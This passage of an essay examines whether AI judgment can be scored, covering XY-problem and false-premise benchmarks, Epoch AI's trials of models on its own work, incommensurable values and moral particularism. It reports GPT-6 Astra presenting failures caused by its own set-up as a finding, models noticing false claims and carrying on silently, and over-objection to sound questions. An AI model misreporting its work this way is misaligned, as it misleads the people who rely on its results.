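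The study has another limitation, which matters more for AI. The researchers counted signs of searching but did not judge whether the student had found a good problem. Art students who search more may also find better problems, or they may have a curiosity that helps their careers in other ways. But a developer who rewarded an AI system for exploring could easily produce one that lists many ways to reframe every request and then picks a poor one.

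### Requests that rest on a mistake

AI researchers usually test a simpler ability, noticing that a request is flawed. Programmers call one version the XY problem. Someone wants X, decides that Y is the way to get it, and asks only about Y. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,115 such requests. In one, someone's icing keeps sliding off their cupcakes and they ask how to thicken it. Recommending cornstarch would answer the question literally, but it would be better to point out that the cakes are still warm.

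The models scored 0.75 to 0.92 for answering the literal request but 0.33 to 0.71 for solving the underlying problem. On real questions from technical help sites, the best models identified the mistake 60% to 63% of the time, compared with 79% to 90% for the human answers. The human figures are probably inflated, because Yerukola and colleagues chose discussions in which someone had already mentioned the XY problem.

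When models could choose between a literal answer and one that addressed the real goal, they chose the second up to 84% of the time. So they can often recognise the better answer even when they don't write it themselves. Telling them the real goal in advance helped, but they still did worse than people.

Only about 10% to 16% of the real questions came from a false belief about how something works. In 43% to 59%, the person had fixed on an unsuitable approach. Checking the facts in a request would therefore miss most of these mistakes. Models are also unreliable at checking facts. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) found that reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false assumptions about health, science and general knowledge, and were only slightly more accurate than models without reasoning.

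A model is less likely to object to a false claim when the claim appears inside a task. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presented 300 false claims to eight models, first alone and then inside an ordinary task with a required format and an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments.

| Model | Corrected the claim alone | Corrected it inside a task |
| --- | --- | --- |
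| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 96.3% | 50.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |

The last column probably exaggerates the failure rate for a single request, because each claim had up to ten task versions and the median number of tries before a model complied was between one and four. The models were also partly following the instruction about comments. But Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B's internal signs of surprise at a false claim were nearly the same in both conditions, so it seems to have detected the error and carried on with the task. Newer models may object more often.

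Telling a model to object more can make it object to sound questions too. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) describes a pilot in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, answered 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones. When instructed to check premises, it contested 74% of the false ones but also 57% of the sound ones, and in one case denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. Using a probe to decide which questions to challenge reduced these rates to 42% and 14%. The gap between them rose from 17 to 28 points, but the model missed more than half of the false premises. Because every request in XYBench contains a mistake, its scores don't measure whether a model also finds mistakes that aren't there.

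Some requests call for a question instead of an objection. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests AI recommendations, sorts replies to flawed requests into four types: answering as if nothing were wrong, repairing the request or answering conditionally, asking for clarification, and refusing. Counting clarifying questions would not be enough to judge a model, because a question can be based on the same mistake as the request. Asking the baker "When did you take the cakes out of the oven?" might reveal that they need to cool, while "Do you want the icing sweeter?" only fills in a missing detail. By the rule for when to stop thinking, a question is worth asking if a possible answer would improve the reply enough to justify the delay. But a system has to suspect that the cakes are warm before it can see the value of asking about them.

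### Epoch AI's trial of models on its own work

Researchers have to choose what to work on without knowing whether any of the options is a mistake, whereas a test request contains a mistake put there to be found. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has given models some of its own tasks, a few of which require this kind of choice. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short reports and planning research. The models got roughly the context a new employee would get, one attempt at each task and no human help.

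In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a tight output limit that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Its count of the failures was correct, but it used the count to answer the wrong question, since the failures were evidence about its own set-up.

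Epoch tested six newer models in November, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

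These weaknesses affect the choice of question. A researcher who reuses an idea usually takes over its question too, and one who keeps to a first attempt never finds out that the question needed changing. Picking out a key finding means seeing which question the results answer, which may not be the original one. The gap between two models with similar benchmark scores suggests that this kind of judgment is partly separate from general capability, though the evidence is limited to a few tasks at one organisation. The weakness may not last, since Claude Fable's average rose by about 17 points between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

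### Ruthenis's definitions of philosophy and wisdom

If people could define what makes a question good, they could test for it directly. Ruthenis's *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, another winner of the 2024 essay competition, attempts this by defining philosophical reasoning as deriving new ontologies. An ontology here is a small set of concepts, such as chemistry's atoms, molecules and reactions, that describes a whole subject well enough to make accurate predictions. It determines which questions about the subject are worth asking.

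The formal version uses low-level facts L₁, L₂ and so on, and a high-level description H. H is a good description if, once you know it, the separate facts tell you almost nothing more about each other:

P(Lᵢ | H and all the other L's) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H)

Suppose the L's describe small patches of a spinning gear. Without any other information, you can learn a lot about one patch from the speed of the next. Once you know H, which here is how fast the gear is turning and what it is made of, learning about one patch adds little to what you know about the others, so you can study them separately. On this account, finding H is philosophical reasoning, while working out the consequences of a known H is ordinary research or engineering.

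The definition gives some guidance on when concepts are bad. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Some materials get lighter when they burn, but metals get heavier, so phlogiston had to have positive weight in one case and negative weight in the other. A concept that needs a new ad hoc assumption for each example has been fitted too closely to the old ones.

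Ruthenis defines wisdom separately, as a check on one's own ways of reasoning. An ordinary heuristic works backwards from an outcome Y to an action X that should bring it about, written Y → X. Wisdom takes that heuristic as its input and predicts what happens to people who use it, written (Y → X) → Y. For example, someone with an early appointment reasons at one in the morning that another chapter will take only fifteen minutes of sleep. They reason the same way after each chapter, and although the estimate is right every time, they are still reading at 6:40. A week later, a wise reader remembers that night and goes to bed, because they now ask what happens when they decide one chapter at a time, rather than how much sleep they will lose to the next chapter.

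The judges gave the essay the second-largest prize, but they also had objections, which AI Impacts published in *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. The philosopher David Manley thought the essay had defined one thing that philosophers do and one thing that wise people do. Theoretical physicists also look for new ontologies, so this does not distinguish philosophy from science. He also asked how the independence condition relates to explanatory and predictive power, the usual standards for theories. Linh Chi Nguyen found many claims "merely stated instead of argued for". Bradford Saad thought the definition captured at best a narrow part of philosophy, and that the essay was bold partly at the expense of caution.

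Their objections are fair, but a definition of one part of wisdom could still help measure that part. A more serious difficulty, which Ruthenis acknowledges, is how to choose the L's. The formula doesn't explain why someone should draw the boundary around the gear, and in ethics the choice of what to include is a value judgement. For example, a planner could find concepts that summarise years of traffic data well even if the data contained nothing about the people who live along the route.

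The essay also predicts that a very capable AI told to earn as much money as possible would work out wisely how to obey, but would not question the order unless its designers had built it to. Chen and colleagues' models behaved a little like this when they registered an error and completed the task anyway.

### Scoring a question by what it leads to

Another option is to judge questions later, by their results. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi did this with careers, but with AI it can be much quicker. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent an AI training technique that was new to them. Epoch compared the improvement with that from a human technique in a recent paper the models had not seen, so nobody had to define a good idea in advance. The models' best ideas achieved at most 15% of the human technique's gain, even though they could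 run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

Although the models could choose their technique, the testers had already set the goal and decided what counted as a gain. The art students' success likewise depended on critics and galleries, so the study shows that searching for problems helped them succeed by the standards of one art world at one time.

Asking experts to rate the questions has the same limitation. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. They favoured ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. A model trained on the ratings predicted their preferences up to 27% better than leading models, but those preferences would probably count against a question that departed from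 the field's assumptions. None of the AI models proposed a null hypothesis (that an effect doesn't exist) without prompting, even though that is sometimes the most useful thing to test. Rudolf Laine, whose essays won the competition's top prize, regards wrong paradigms as a kind of strategic error that AI may do little to correct.

Some framings are still better than others. Phlogiston theory failed by its supporters' own standards, because they also wanted to explain why metals gain weight when burned. Once told that the cakes were warm, the baker with the sliding icing would agree that how to thicken it was the wrong question. Testers can grade advice by that kind of agreement, because the standard comes from the person's own goal. With a penalty for objecting to sound requests, this would make question choice a reasonable fourth target for everyday advice, since the three existing targets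 don't cover it.

The method works much less well on wicked problems, where the people affected want different things. A city that blames street crime on too few police will probably count arrests, and one that blames a lack of opportunity will probably count jobs. Both could report success while their residents disagree about whether anything has improved. To score advice to either city, a tester would have to consult people who never asked for it and then decide whose description of the problem to use.

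## Choosing between goods that conflict

Even when everyone agrees on the question and knows the facts, the answer may require giving up one good thing for another. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who depended on him. With a perfect forecast of how much he would help the war effort and how unhappy she would be, he would still have had to decide how to weigh one against the other.

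Philosophers call options like these incommensurable. Ruth Chang explains in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) that the word covers several related ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses it for cases where neither option is better and yet they are not equally good. In this sense, the word applies to options rather than to the kinds of good they contain. Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that nobody hesitates between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, although lives and cake have no common unit.

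### The small-improvement argument

The main argument that such cases exist uses Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist.

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career, say the same job with a little more pay, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
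4. If the two original careers had been equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other. The improved legal career would then beat the musical one, and it doesn't. So the careers were not equal.

Two piles of £100 behave differently, because a single extra penny makes one pile worth more. Philosophers disagree about what the argument shows.

| Reading | How the careers relate | How someone could settle the choice |
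| --- | --- | --- |
| Incomparable (Raz) | No comparison holds between them | Take either, since good reasons support both |
| On a par (Chang) | They are comparable, but neither better, worse nor equal | Commit to one |
| Vague (John Broome) | It is indeterminate which is better | Make the standard more exact |
| Unknown | One is better, or they are equal, but nobody can tell | Find out more, if possible |

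Chang argues in *The possibility of parity* (2002) that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Mozart and Michelangelo worked in such different fields that it seems wrong to call either more creative, or to call them equally creative. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that final sculptor. Chang thinks that one small step in a single respect cannot make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo. Luke Elson objects that this resembles the old paradox in which removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain would still be a heap.

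Broome's argument for vagueness also uses a series, in which the legal career keeps improving. It eventually becomes clearly better than the musical one, but no particular pay rise marks the change. Just before that point, it is false that music is better and unclear whether law is. Broome holds that if it is false that music is better than law, and not false that law is better than music, then law is better. Law would then be better in the unclear cases too, so they wouldn't be unclear. He concludes that vagueness and incommensurability can't both exist, and since "better" is obviously vague, he rejects incommensurability. Several philosophers have found counterexamples to his principle, which weakens his argument.

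Most philosophers who work on the subject think the choice facing Sartre's student would stay hard even if he knew everything, and it is hard to say which missing fact would settle it. The view that we are merely ignorant of which option is better does, however, keep the ordinary logic of "better" intact.

The disagreement matters less for writing a test than one might expect, because on the first three readings there may be no single right answer, and on the fourth there is one but the tester doesn't know it.

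### When every option leaves something owing

Many moral conflicts have a clear answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives an example from Plato, in which it would be wrong to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has lost his mind, even though one ought to repay debts. Other conflicts are tragic because every choice seems to involve doing wrong. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon must either sacrifice his daughter or abandon the fleet he commands.

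Bernard Williams argued in "Ethical Consistency" (1965) that conflicts between duties differ from conflicts between beliefs. A person who finds that two of their beliefs contradict each other can drop the false one with nothing left over, but acting on one of two conflicting duties does not show that the other was false. The duty not acted on leaves what philosophers call a moral remainder, which may be regret, an apology or a debt.

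Some philosophers deny that genuine dilemmas exist, because they seem to lead to a contradiction. Suppose I ought to do A, I ought to do B, and I can't do both. If two separate duties add up to a duty to do both things, then I ought to do both. If I can do whatever I ought to do, then I can do both, which contradicts the assumption that I can't. *Moral dilemmas* (Nair, 2015) explains that we must either give up one of these principles or deny that there are dilemmas. Williams gave up the principle that duties add up. People who deny dilemmas say that only one of the duties was ever real, or that the weaker one lapsed.

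Feelings are the main evidence on the other side. Guilt is appropriate only if one ought to have acted differently, yet in some cases it seems appropriate whatever one does. Someone who denies that these are real dilemmas can answer that the appropriate feeling is regret, which doesn't imply wrongdoing. Williams himself later described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own and rightly feels worse about it than any bystander. I think this answer explains much of the evidence, but it seems strained for Agamemnon, whose daughter would surely have a complaint against him.

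Tragedy doesn't require incommensurability either. In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. The choice is terrible even if the children's lives are exactly equal in value. Regret also doesn't show that two options were incommensurable, since someone can choose the better option and reasonably miss something that only the other offered.

Rosalind Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) separates deciding what to do from judging what someone has done. A person can make the right decision and still have cause for regret, and in the worst cases the decision mars a good person's life. Hursthouse also allows that two good people facing the same decision, such as whether to have doctors keep their unconscious mother alive for another year, could choose differently and both act well.

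This leaves more to do after the choice. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it can honestly tell the family of the one she turns away that she gave the bed to someone else, look for a bed in another hospital, and stay to answer their questions. In the house case, suppose the father does have to move. His daughter could tell him it is all for the best, or she could admit that he is losing something he had good reason to want and let him decide which of his things to take. A test that graded only the decision about moving would give both responses the same mark.

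Some conflicts disappear on closer inspection. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) gives a theorem on when refining one's options and values has some chance of revealing an option that does better on every value. Sartre's student, for example, might have found resistance work in his own town. But a closer look sometimes adds options without resolving the conflict.

### What a test can still mark wrong

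A partial ordering ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. One way to build such an ordering is to allow a range of reasonable weights and rank one option above another only if it wins at every weight in the range. Suppose the legal career scores 8 out of 10 for pay and 3 for fulfilment, the musical career scores 3 and 9, and pay could reasonably count for anything from 40% to 60% of the total, with fulfilment making up the rest. The musical career wins by 6.6 to 5.0 when pay counts for 40%, and the legal career wins by 6.0 to 5.4 when pay counts for 60%, so the two are left unranked.

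| Option (pay, fulfilment) | Pay counts 40% | Pay counts 50% | Pay counts 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Music (3, 9) | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Law (8, 3) | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Law with a small rise (9, 3) | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Much better legal job (10, 5) | 7.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 |

Music beats law at a weight of 40% and loses at 60%, so neither ranks above the other, even if the legal job comes with a small pay rise. The much better legal job wins at every weight. A tester can therefore mark some answers wrong, such as choosing music over that job, or choosing the first legal job over the same job with the pay rise. But to set one right answer between music and the first legal job, the tester has to pick a weight, and the answer would be music at 50% and law at 60%.

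Training can hide this choice. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer and fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. A common formula is

P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r is the score. If 60 of 100 people pick law, the model learns that law is better by about 0.41. Every one of the hundred might have thought that neither career was better and clicked a button because the form required it. Training a system to maximise the score then pushes it towards recommending law, a ranking that nobody has justified.

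Wang makes the general point that a person who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and then talked themselves into a preference. Data on choices don't distinguish these. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers and finds that most didn't define values and used preferences as a stand-in, which risks reducing values to binary choices. The model of human judgment in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) instead keeps a person's priorities separate and lets them conflict.

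Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. MINT Lab's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* summarises Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov's argument that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and training on a written constitution all fail to justify a system's answers where reasonable people disagree, or make them politically legitimate. A tester could accept any defensible answer, but would then have to decide which answers are defensible.

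### Chang's proposal for AI

Chang wants AI systems to recognise hard choices, meaning choices between options on a par, and hand them to people. In *Human in the Loop!*, she argues that flipping a coin is acceptable when options are incomparable, or when it is uncertain or indeterminate which is better, but not when they are on a par. With options on a par, a person can commit to one, which creates a new reason for choosing it. For example, someone who commits to being a philosopher then has more reason to be one than to be a lawyer.

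According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang objects to having a system predict what a person would commit to instead of letting them commit. She argues that a prediction isn't a commitment, so human and machine values will drift apart if nobody actually commits. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she compares a system that ranks every option to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. Each choice may be reasonable, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted.

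Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes how her team is trying to build this. In recruitment, a system would rank candidates by stated criteria and flag hard choices to the hiring committee. The committee would say which values matter most for the post, and its answer would shape the algorithm's later decisions. The team is also working on an app that helps people see the values at stake in a personal choice and asks what they are willing to commit to. The project lasts one year and uses simplified models.

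Wang agrees that current systems don't identify incommensurable options but finds Chang's account too general, because it doesn't engage with particular technologies. Systems that combine several objectives into one score assume that any two options can be ranked. Others list every option that nothing else beats on all objectives, but that list can include both the cake and preventing the Holocaust. Wang suggests giving a system several slightly different sets of weights and treating a choice as hard when they rank the options differently. The table of careers works this way, but someone would still have to choose the weights. A self-driving car also can't stop to consult its passenger about each trade-off between comfort and risk.

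Commitment also seems better suited to choices about one's own life than to choices about other people's. If I commit to music, I gain a reason to practise, but a surgeon who commits to treating the sickest patients first gives a less sick patient no new reason to accept missing out on a liver.

### Whether models notice hard choices

Chatbots can say that a choice is hard, but they may rarely do so. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of two patients should get a kidney, given facts such as their ages, drinking habits and number of dependents. Across 14 pairs, people chose against the majority 17% of the time. The models, which each answered every question 60 times, did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. They also rarely chose to flip a coin when given that option, and rewording it as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information"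 made little difference.

Some models followed nearly fixed priorities. DeepSeek always favoured the younger patient, whatever the patients' health and drinking habits, and a system with a rule like that will never treat such a choice as hard. Training four open models on 3,960 human decisions made them flip the coin more often, but often in the wrong cases. Over 60% of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip in over 75% of the cases where the person had.

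These results show that the models were more decisive than people, but that doesn't mean they failed to recognise parity. A hundred people's answers could vary even if each person held a firm opinion. On Chang's view, someone who saw that two patients were on a par should refuse to flip the coin.

Models don't always pick a side when values conflict. In *Are We Aligned?* (2025), models consistently put safety ahead of human autonomy and transparency, but the Gemini Flash models and phi-4 expressed no clear preference in more than half of the conflicts between fairness and privacy. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models matched human judgments where people mostly agreed, but missed the range of opinion where people were divided, and relied on a narrower set of values. Prompting them to consider more values substantially reduced the gap between their judgments and people's.

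### Whether models trade values off consistently

A system could also be decisive for a good reason, if it had a stable view of how much each value matters. The evidence that models have such a view is mixed at best. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, a standard questionnaire about values and then 1,440 questions about concrete conflicts. When they faced conflicts, all ten models gave higher priority to respect for tradition and concern for people one is close to than they had on the questionnaire, and eight gave lower priority to concern for everyone's welfare.

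Assigning roles to the models shifted their priorities further. In a dispute over mass surveillance, for example, a model could argue as a security official or as a civil-rights activist. For 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest when the model argued for it, lowest when it argued against it, and in between when it had no role. The models were partly just following instructions, as a barrister can argue either side without changing her mind. But the trade-off a user sees may still come from the prompt.

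Retelling the same story can also change a model's verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 2,939 personal quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small changes of wording flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as often as models disagree with themselves on identical text. Changing the point of view of the narration flipped 24.3%. Verdicts that nobody was to blame flipped most easily. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) also found that models' value preferences were inconsistent between short and long answers.

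Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, came closest to testing small improvements. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements describing outcomes, from least to most desirable. Models then chose between each version and 30 fixed rivals. Someone who finds two options incommensurable may not switch when one is slightly improved, but has no reason to choose the improved option less often than before. Ajayi and colleagues counted how often a model's choices met this standard across all seven versions.

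| Model | Better version chosen in direct comparison | Never less favoured after an improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 98% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 99% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 99% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 96% | 25% |

The models nearly always identified the better version, but often failed to apply that judgment when a rival was involved. Results were worst, and reasoning helped least, for statements about religion and personal freedom, where people disagree most. Most curves mainly rose, but the test is strict and counts even one small dip as a failure.

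Ajayi and colleagues also report that models usually chose decisively, picking the same option almost every time. But they used a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer nearly every time, so even a slight preference would look like a firm one.

A better test of whether a model recognises a hard choice would let the model decline to rank the options, then change one option and repeat the question. In the careers example, the model should decline to rank law and music, decline again after the small rise, rank the job with the rise above the same job without it, and choose the much better legal job over music. Passing wouldn't prove that the model recognised parity, because someone merely unsure which career was better could answer the same way. But it would rule out both a fixed ranking and a habit of calling every question difficult.

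### Whether every choice reveals an exchange rate

Economists can reply that when people have to choose, their choices show how much of one good they will give up for another. If a person with the scores in the table takes the legal job, pay must count for more than about 55% of their decision. Likewise, the design of a car that brakes gently implies a rate of exchange between comfort and other goods, whether or not its engineers wrote one down. On this view, incommensurability is only something people claim before they decide, so a test may as well score the rate they act on.

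Some also argue that people need a complete ranking of their options. Suppose someone picks music over law, later swaps it for a legal career slightly worse than the one they turned down, and then swaps that for a slightly worse musical one. If the careers are incommensurable, each swap seems permissible, but the person ends up with a worse musical career than the one they started with. A complete ranking would prevent this, but so would a rule against taking anything worse than an option one has already had. Chang answers that commitment gives people a reason not to swap, and Broome answers that a person who swaps must disown the earlier choice.

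The argument for the 55% figure is also circular, because the figure follows only if the person had a single weight in mind. Wang's traveller might have picked Lisbon without one. Philosophers make the same complaint about evidence that large models have coherent values, which Ajayi and colleagues set out to test. Fitting a numerical score to a fixed set of choices is easy, but predicting new choices is difficult. A single score may not be the best fit either, since *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several rankings do better than one.

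Raz gives an example where asking for an exchange rate between goods is a mistake. Most people would be indignant if offered money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks they are refusing to compare companionship with money, though an economist could record that they value companionship more than the sum offered. He thinks this refusal is part of what it is to have such a relationship.

The reply is much stronger for institutions that make the same trade-off repeatedly. If a health service spends £60,000 to gain a year of life on one ward and £20,000 on another, moving £60,000 from the first to the second would lose one year and gain three. Using one rate everywhere avoids this waste, but £30,000 would avoid it as well as £50,000, so consistency can't show which rate is right.

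Liver allocation in the United States has the same structure. In a study that Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of rules for sharing livers across the country. Sharing more widely reduces regional inequality but means longer journeys, which can damage the livers. The researchers could use the simulations to eliminate any rule that did worse than another on every measure, and they left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once policymakers have chosen a rule, a test can fairly check whether an AI system follows it, although a perfect score wouldn't show that the rule was a good choice.

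## Whether good judgment can be written down as criteria

A rule for allocating donor livers covers one kind of decision, but an adviser faces all kinds, so written criteria for scoring its judgment must also work in cases nobody foresaw. Some philosophers think no list of criteria could do this, however long. If they are right, the replacement claim fails for any set of written criteria, including the three targets with salience or question choice added.

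### McDowell's case against a code

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that kindness takes more than paying attention to other people's feelings. Sometimes what matters most is that somebody has a right to something, even though respecting it will upset someone else. If kindness is a virtue, and so leads only to right action, a kind person has to recognise these cases, which takes the sensitivity that makes people fair. The same goes for every other virtue. McDowell concludes that "kindness" and "fairness" are labels for different uses of a single sensitivity. The Aretai group makes a similar claim about expertise.

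McDowell thinks that sensitivity can't be written down as a set of principles. He rejects the picture of a virtuous person who knows some universal principles, notices the facts and deduces what to do, because he thinks no adult's moral outlook fits into such principles. However carefully she wrote a code, she would meet cases where applying it mechanically struck her as wrong. She need not have changed her mind, because the code never captured her views in the first place. She couldn't rank her concerns in advance either, since which one matters most depends on the situation.

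This makes moral judgment look arbitrary, because no principle connects one verdict with another. McDowell answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2 and gets everything right up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008, insisting he is going on as before. Nothing he wrote or said earlier ruled this out. Other people continue with 1002 because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. If even arithmetic depends on that shared sense, moral judgment isn't irrational for depending on it too.

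The reply defends judgment without a code, but it doesn't show that morality has no code. "Add 2" is a good rule, regardless of why people follow it in the same way. McDowell's claim that every moral code will meet a counterexample rests mainly on how implausible he finds the alternative. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if the rule-following argument were the whole case, it would apply wherever people use concepts, and moral principles would be no worse off than the rules of logic.

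### Reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy argues for moral particularism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible form of this view allows that there may be some moral principles but denies that sound moral thought depends on them. Dancy's main premise is holism about reasons, the claim that a feature counting in favour of one action may count against another or be irrelevant to it.

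This goes further than saying that reasons can be outweighed. The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that having made a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, though something else may count for more. Dancy denies that it always counts in favour. If I have promised not to keep my next three promises, it is doubtful that this gives me any reason to break them. Similarly, wiping someone's brow is considerate, but if he is sweating from the effort of torturing a prisoner, his sweat is no reason to wipe it. Dancy argues in his encyclopedia entry that reasons for belief work the same way. An object's looking red is normally a reason to think it is red, but if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to think the object is blue.

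A rubric with fixed weights is a small version of Ross's theory, so holism applies to it directly. Suppose an evaluator scores conversation. Let J be 1 if the speaker makes a joke and 0 if not, and let D be 1 if the speaker is telling a family about a death. With fixed weights,

score = aJ + bD

Joking changes the score by a in both settings. If a is positive, a joke earns points with the bereaved family, and if a is negative, it loses points at a party. Changing b doesn't help, because it raises or lowers the joker and the serious speaker equally. The evaluator needs a term for the combination:

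score = aJ + bD + cJD

If a rubric gives a joke 2 points but subtracts 5 when the audience is family, the joke scores 2 at the party and −3 with the family. Each exception like this needs its own term. A rubric with 20 criteria, the minimum in MoReBench, has 190 pairs of criteria and over a million possible combinations, so writing out the exceptions is practical only if few of them matter.

MoReBench's experts avoided much of the problem by writing a separate rubric for each dilemma, with weights to suit it. But they had to judge each case first, and their weights don't carry over to other dilemmas. Weights can be wrong even within one dilemma, because the value of a feature depends on the rest of the answer. In the house case, gentle wording would improve a letter that explained the offer and left the choice to the father, but it would make a manipulative letter worse by making it more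 likely to work.

### Principles that name their exceptions

Holism alone doesn't rule out a code. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that the changes of direction may follow rules, as they do in the second formula. On their reading of Kant, the fact that an action would make someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness is compatible with the moral law, and counts for nothing otherwise. Kant would then accept both holism and principles.

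Dancy replies that if holism were true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. If goodness were the same thing as pleasure without malice, it would be no accident that pleasure counts in an action's favour unless the pleasure is malicious.

They also argue that wisdom requires a code. A wise person judges new cases reliably, which would be hard to explain unless only a finite number of features could be reasons, and only a finite number of conditions could strengthen or cancel them in regular ways. *Principled Ethics*, a review of their 2006 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lists five kinds of particularism they reject. The most relevant to a rubric is the claim that no finite set of principles captures every moral truth. Mark Schroeder objects that people know many other things without principles, and that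 the argument assumes a degree of wisdom that people may not have. If moral skill covers a wide range of cases but can fail in completely new ones, a few rough principles may be enough to explain it.

Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, describes possible exceptions. A sadist's pleasure may not count in favour of an act, but other pleasure does. A promise counts unless it was obtained by coercion or deception, or is a promise to do wrong. Some features need no exceptions. Theft counts against an act even when the act is right, as when someone steals a stranger's change to phone for an ambulance.

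Dancy objects that these expanded principles no longer state reasons. The fact that nobody forced me to promise is an "enabling condition", which lets the promise be a reason to keep my word but is not itself a reason. He may be right, but this would matter little to someone writing a rubric, who needs a formula that gives the right answer, whichever part of it is the reason. Dancy even allows that we might reach a point where nobody could think of another exception. McDowell's prediction that the exceptions will never run out is the greater threat to written criteria.

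It is easier to write a criterion that always counts in the same direction if it uses a word that already involves a moral judgment. Roger Crisp suggests that an action's being just or honest is always a reason to do it. "Treats everyone fairly" may well always count in favor, but a grader still has to decide what is fair. Nobody could apply a list of such criteria without further judgment, so it is not a code in the sense that matters here.

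### Patterns that nobody can state

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith defend moral principles by looking at how people learn moral words. Their *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000, describes someone who judges an action wrong because it breaks a promise, then right because it saved a life, then wrong again because many more lives were lost as a result. The judgment depends on the facts, but people learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of cases and then apply it to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that wrong actions must share a pattern that learners pick up. The pattern could be complicated, such as having at least one feature from some list. Games could share a pattern of that kind even if, as Wittgenstein thought, they have only overlapping resemblances and no single feature in common.

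*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) gathers several replies. Jay Garfield argues that a pattern would have to be fairly short for people to learn it, and nobody has managed to write one down. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than a penguin, which suggests that they learn what typical examples are like rather than what all examples share. Tsu adds that people consistently apply the word "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different structures and chemical compositions.

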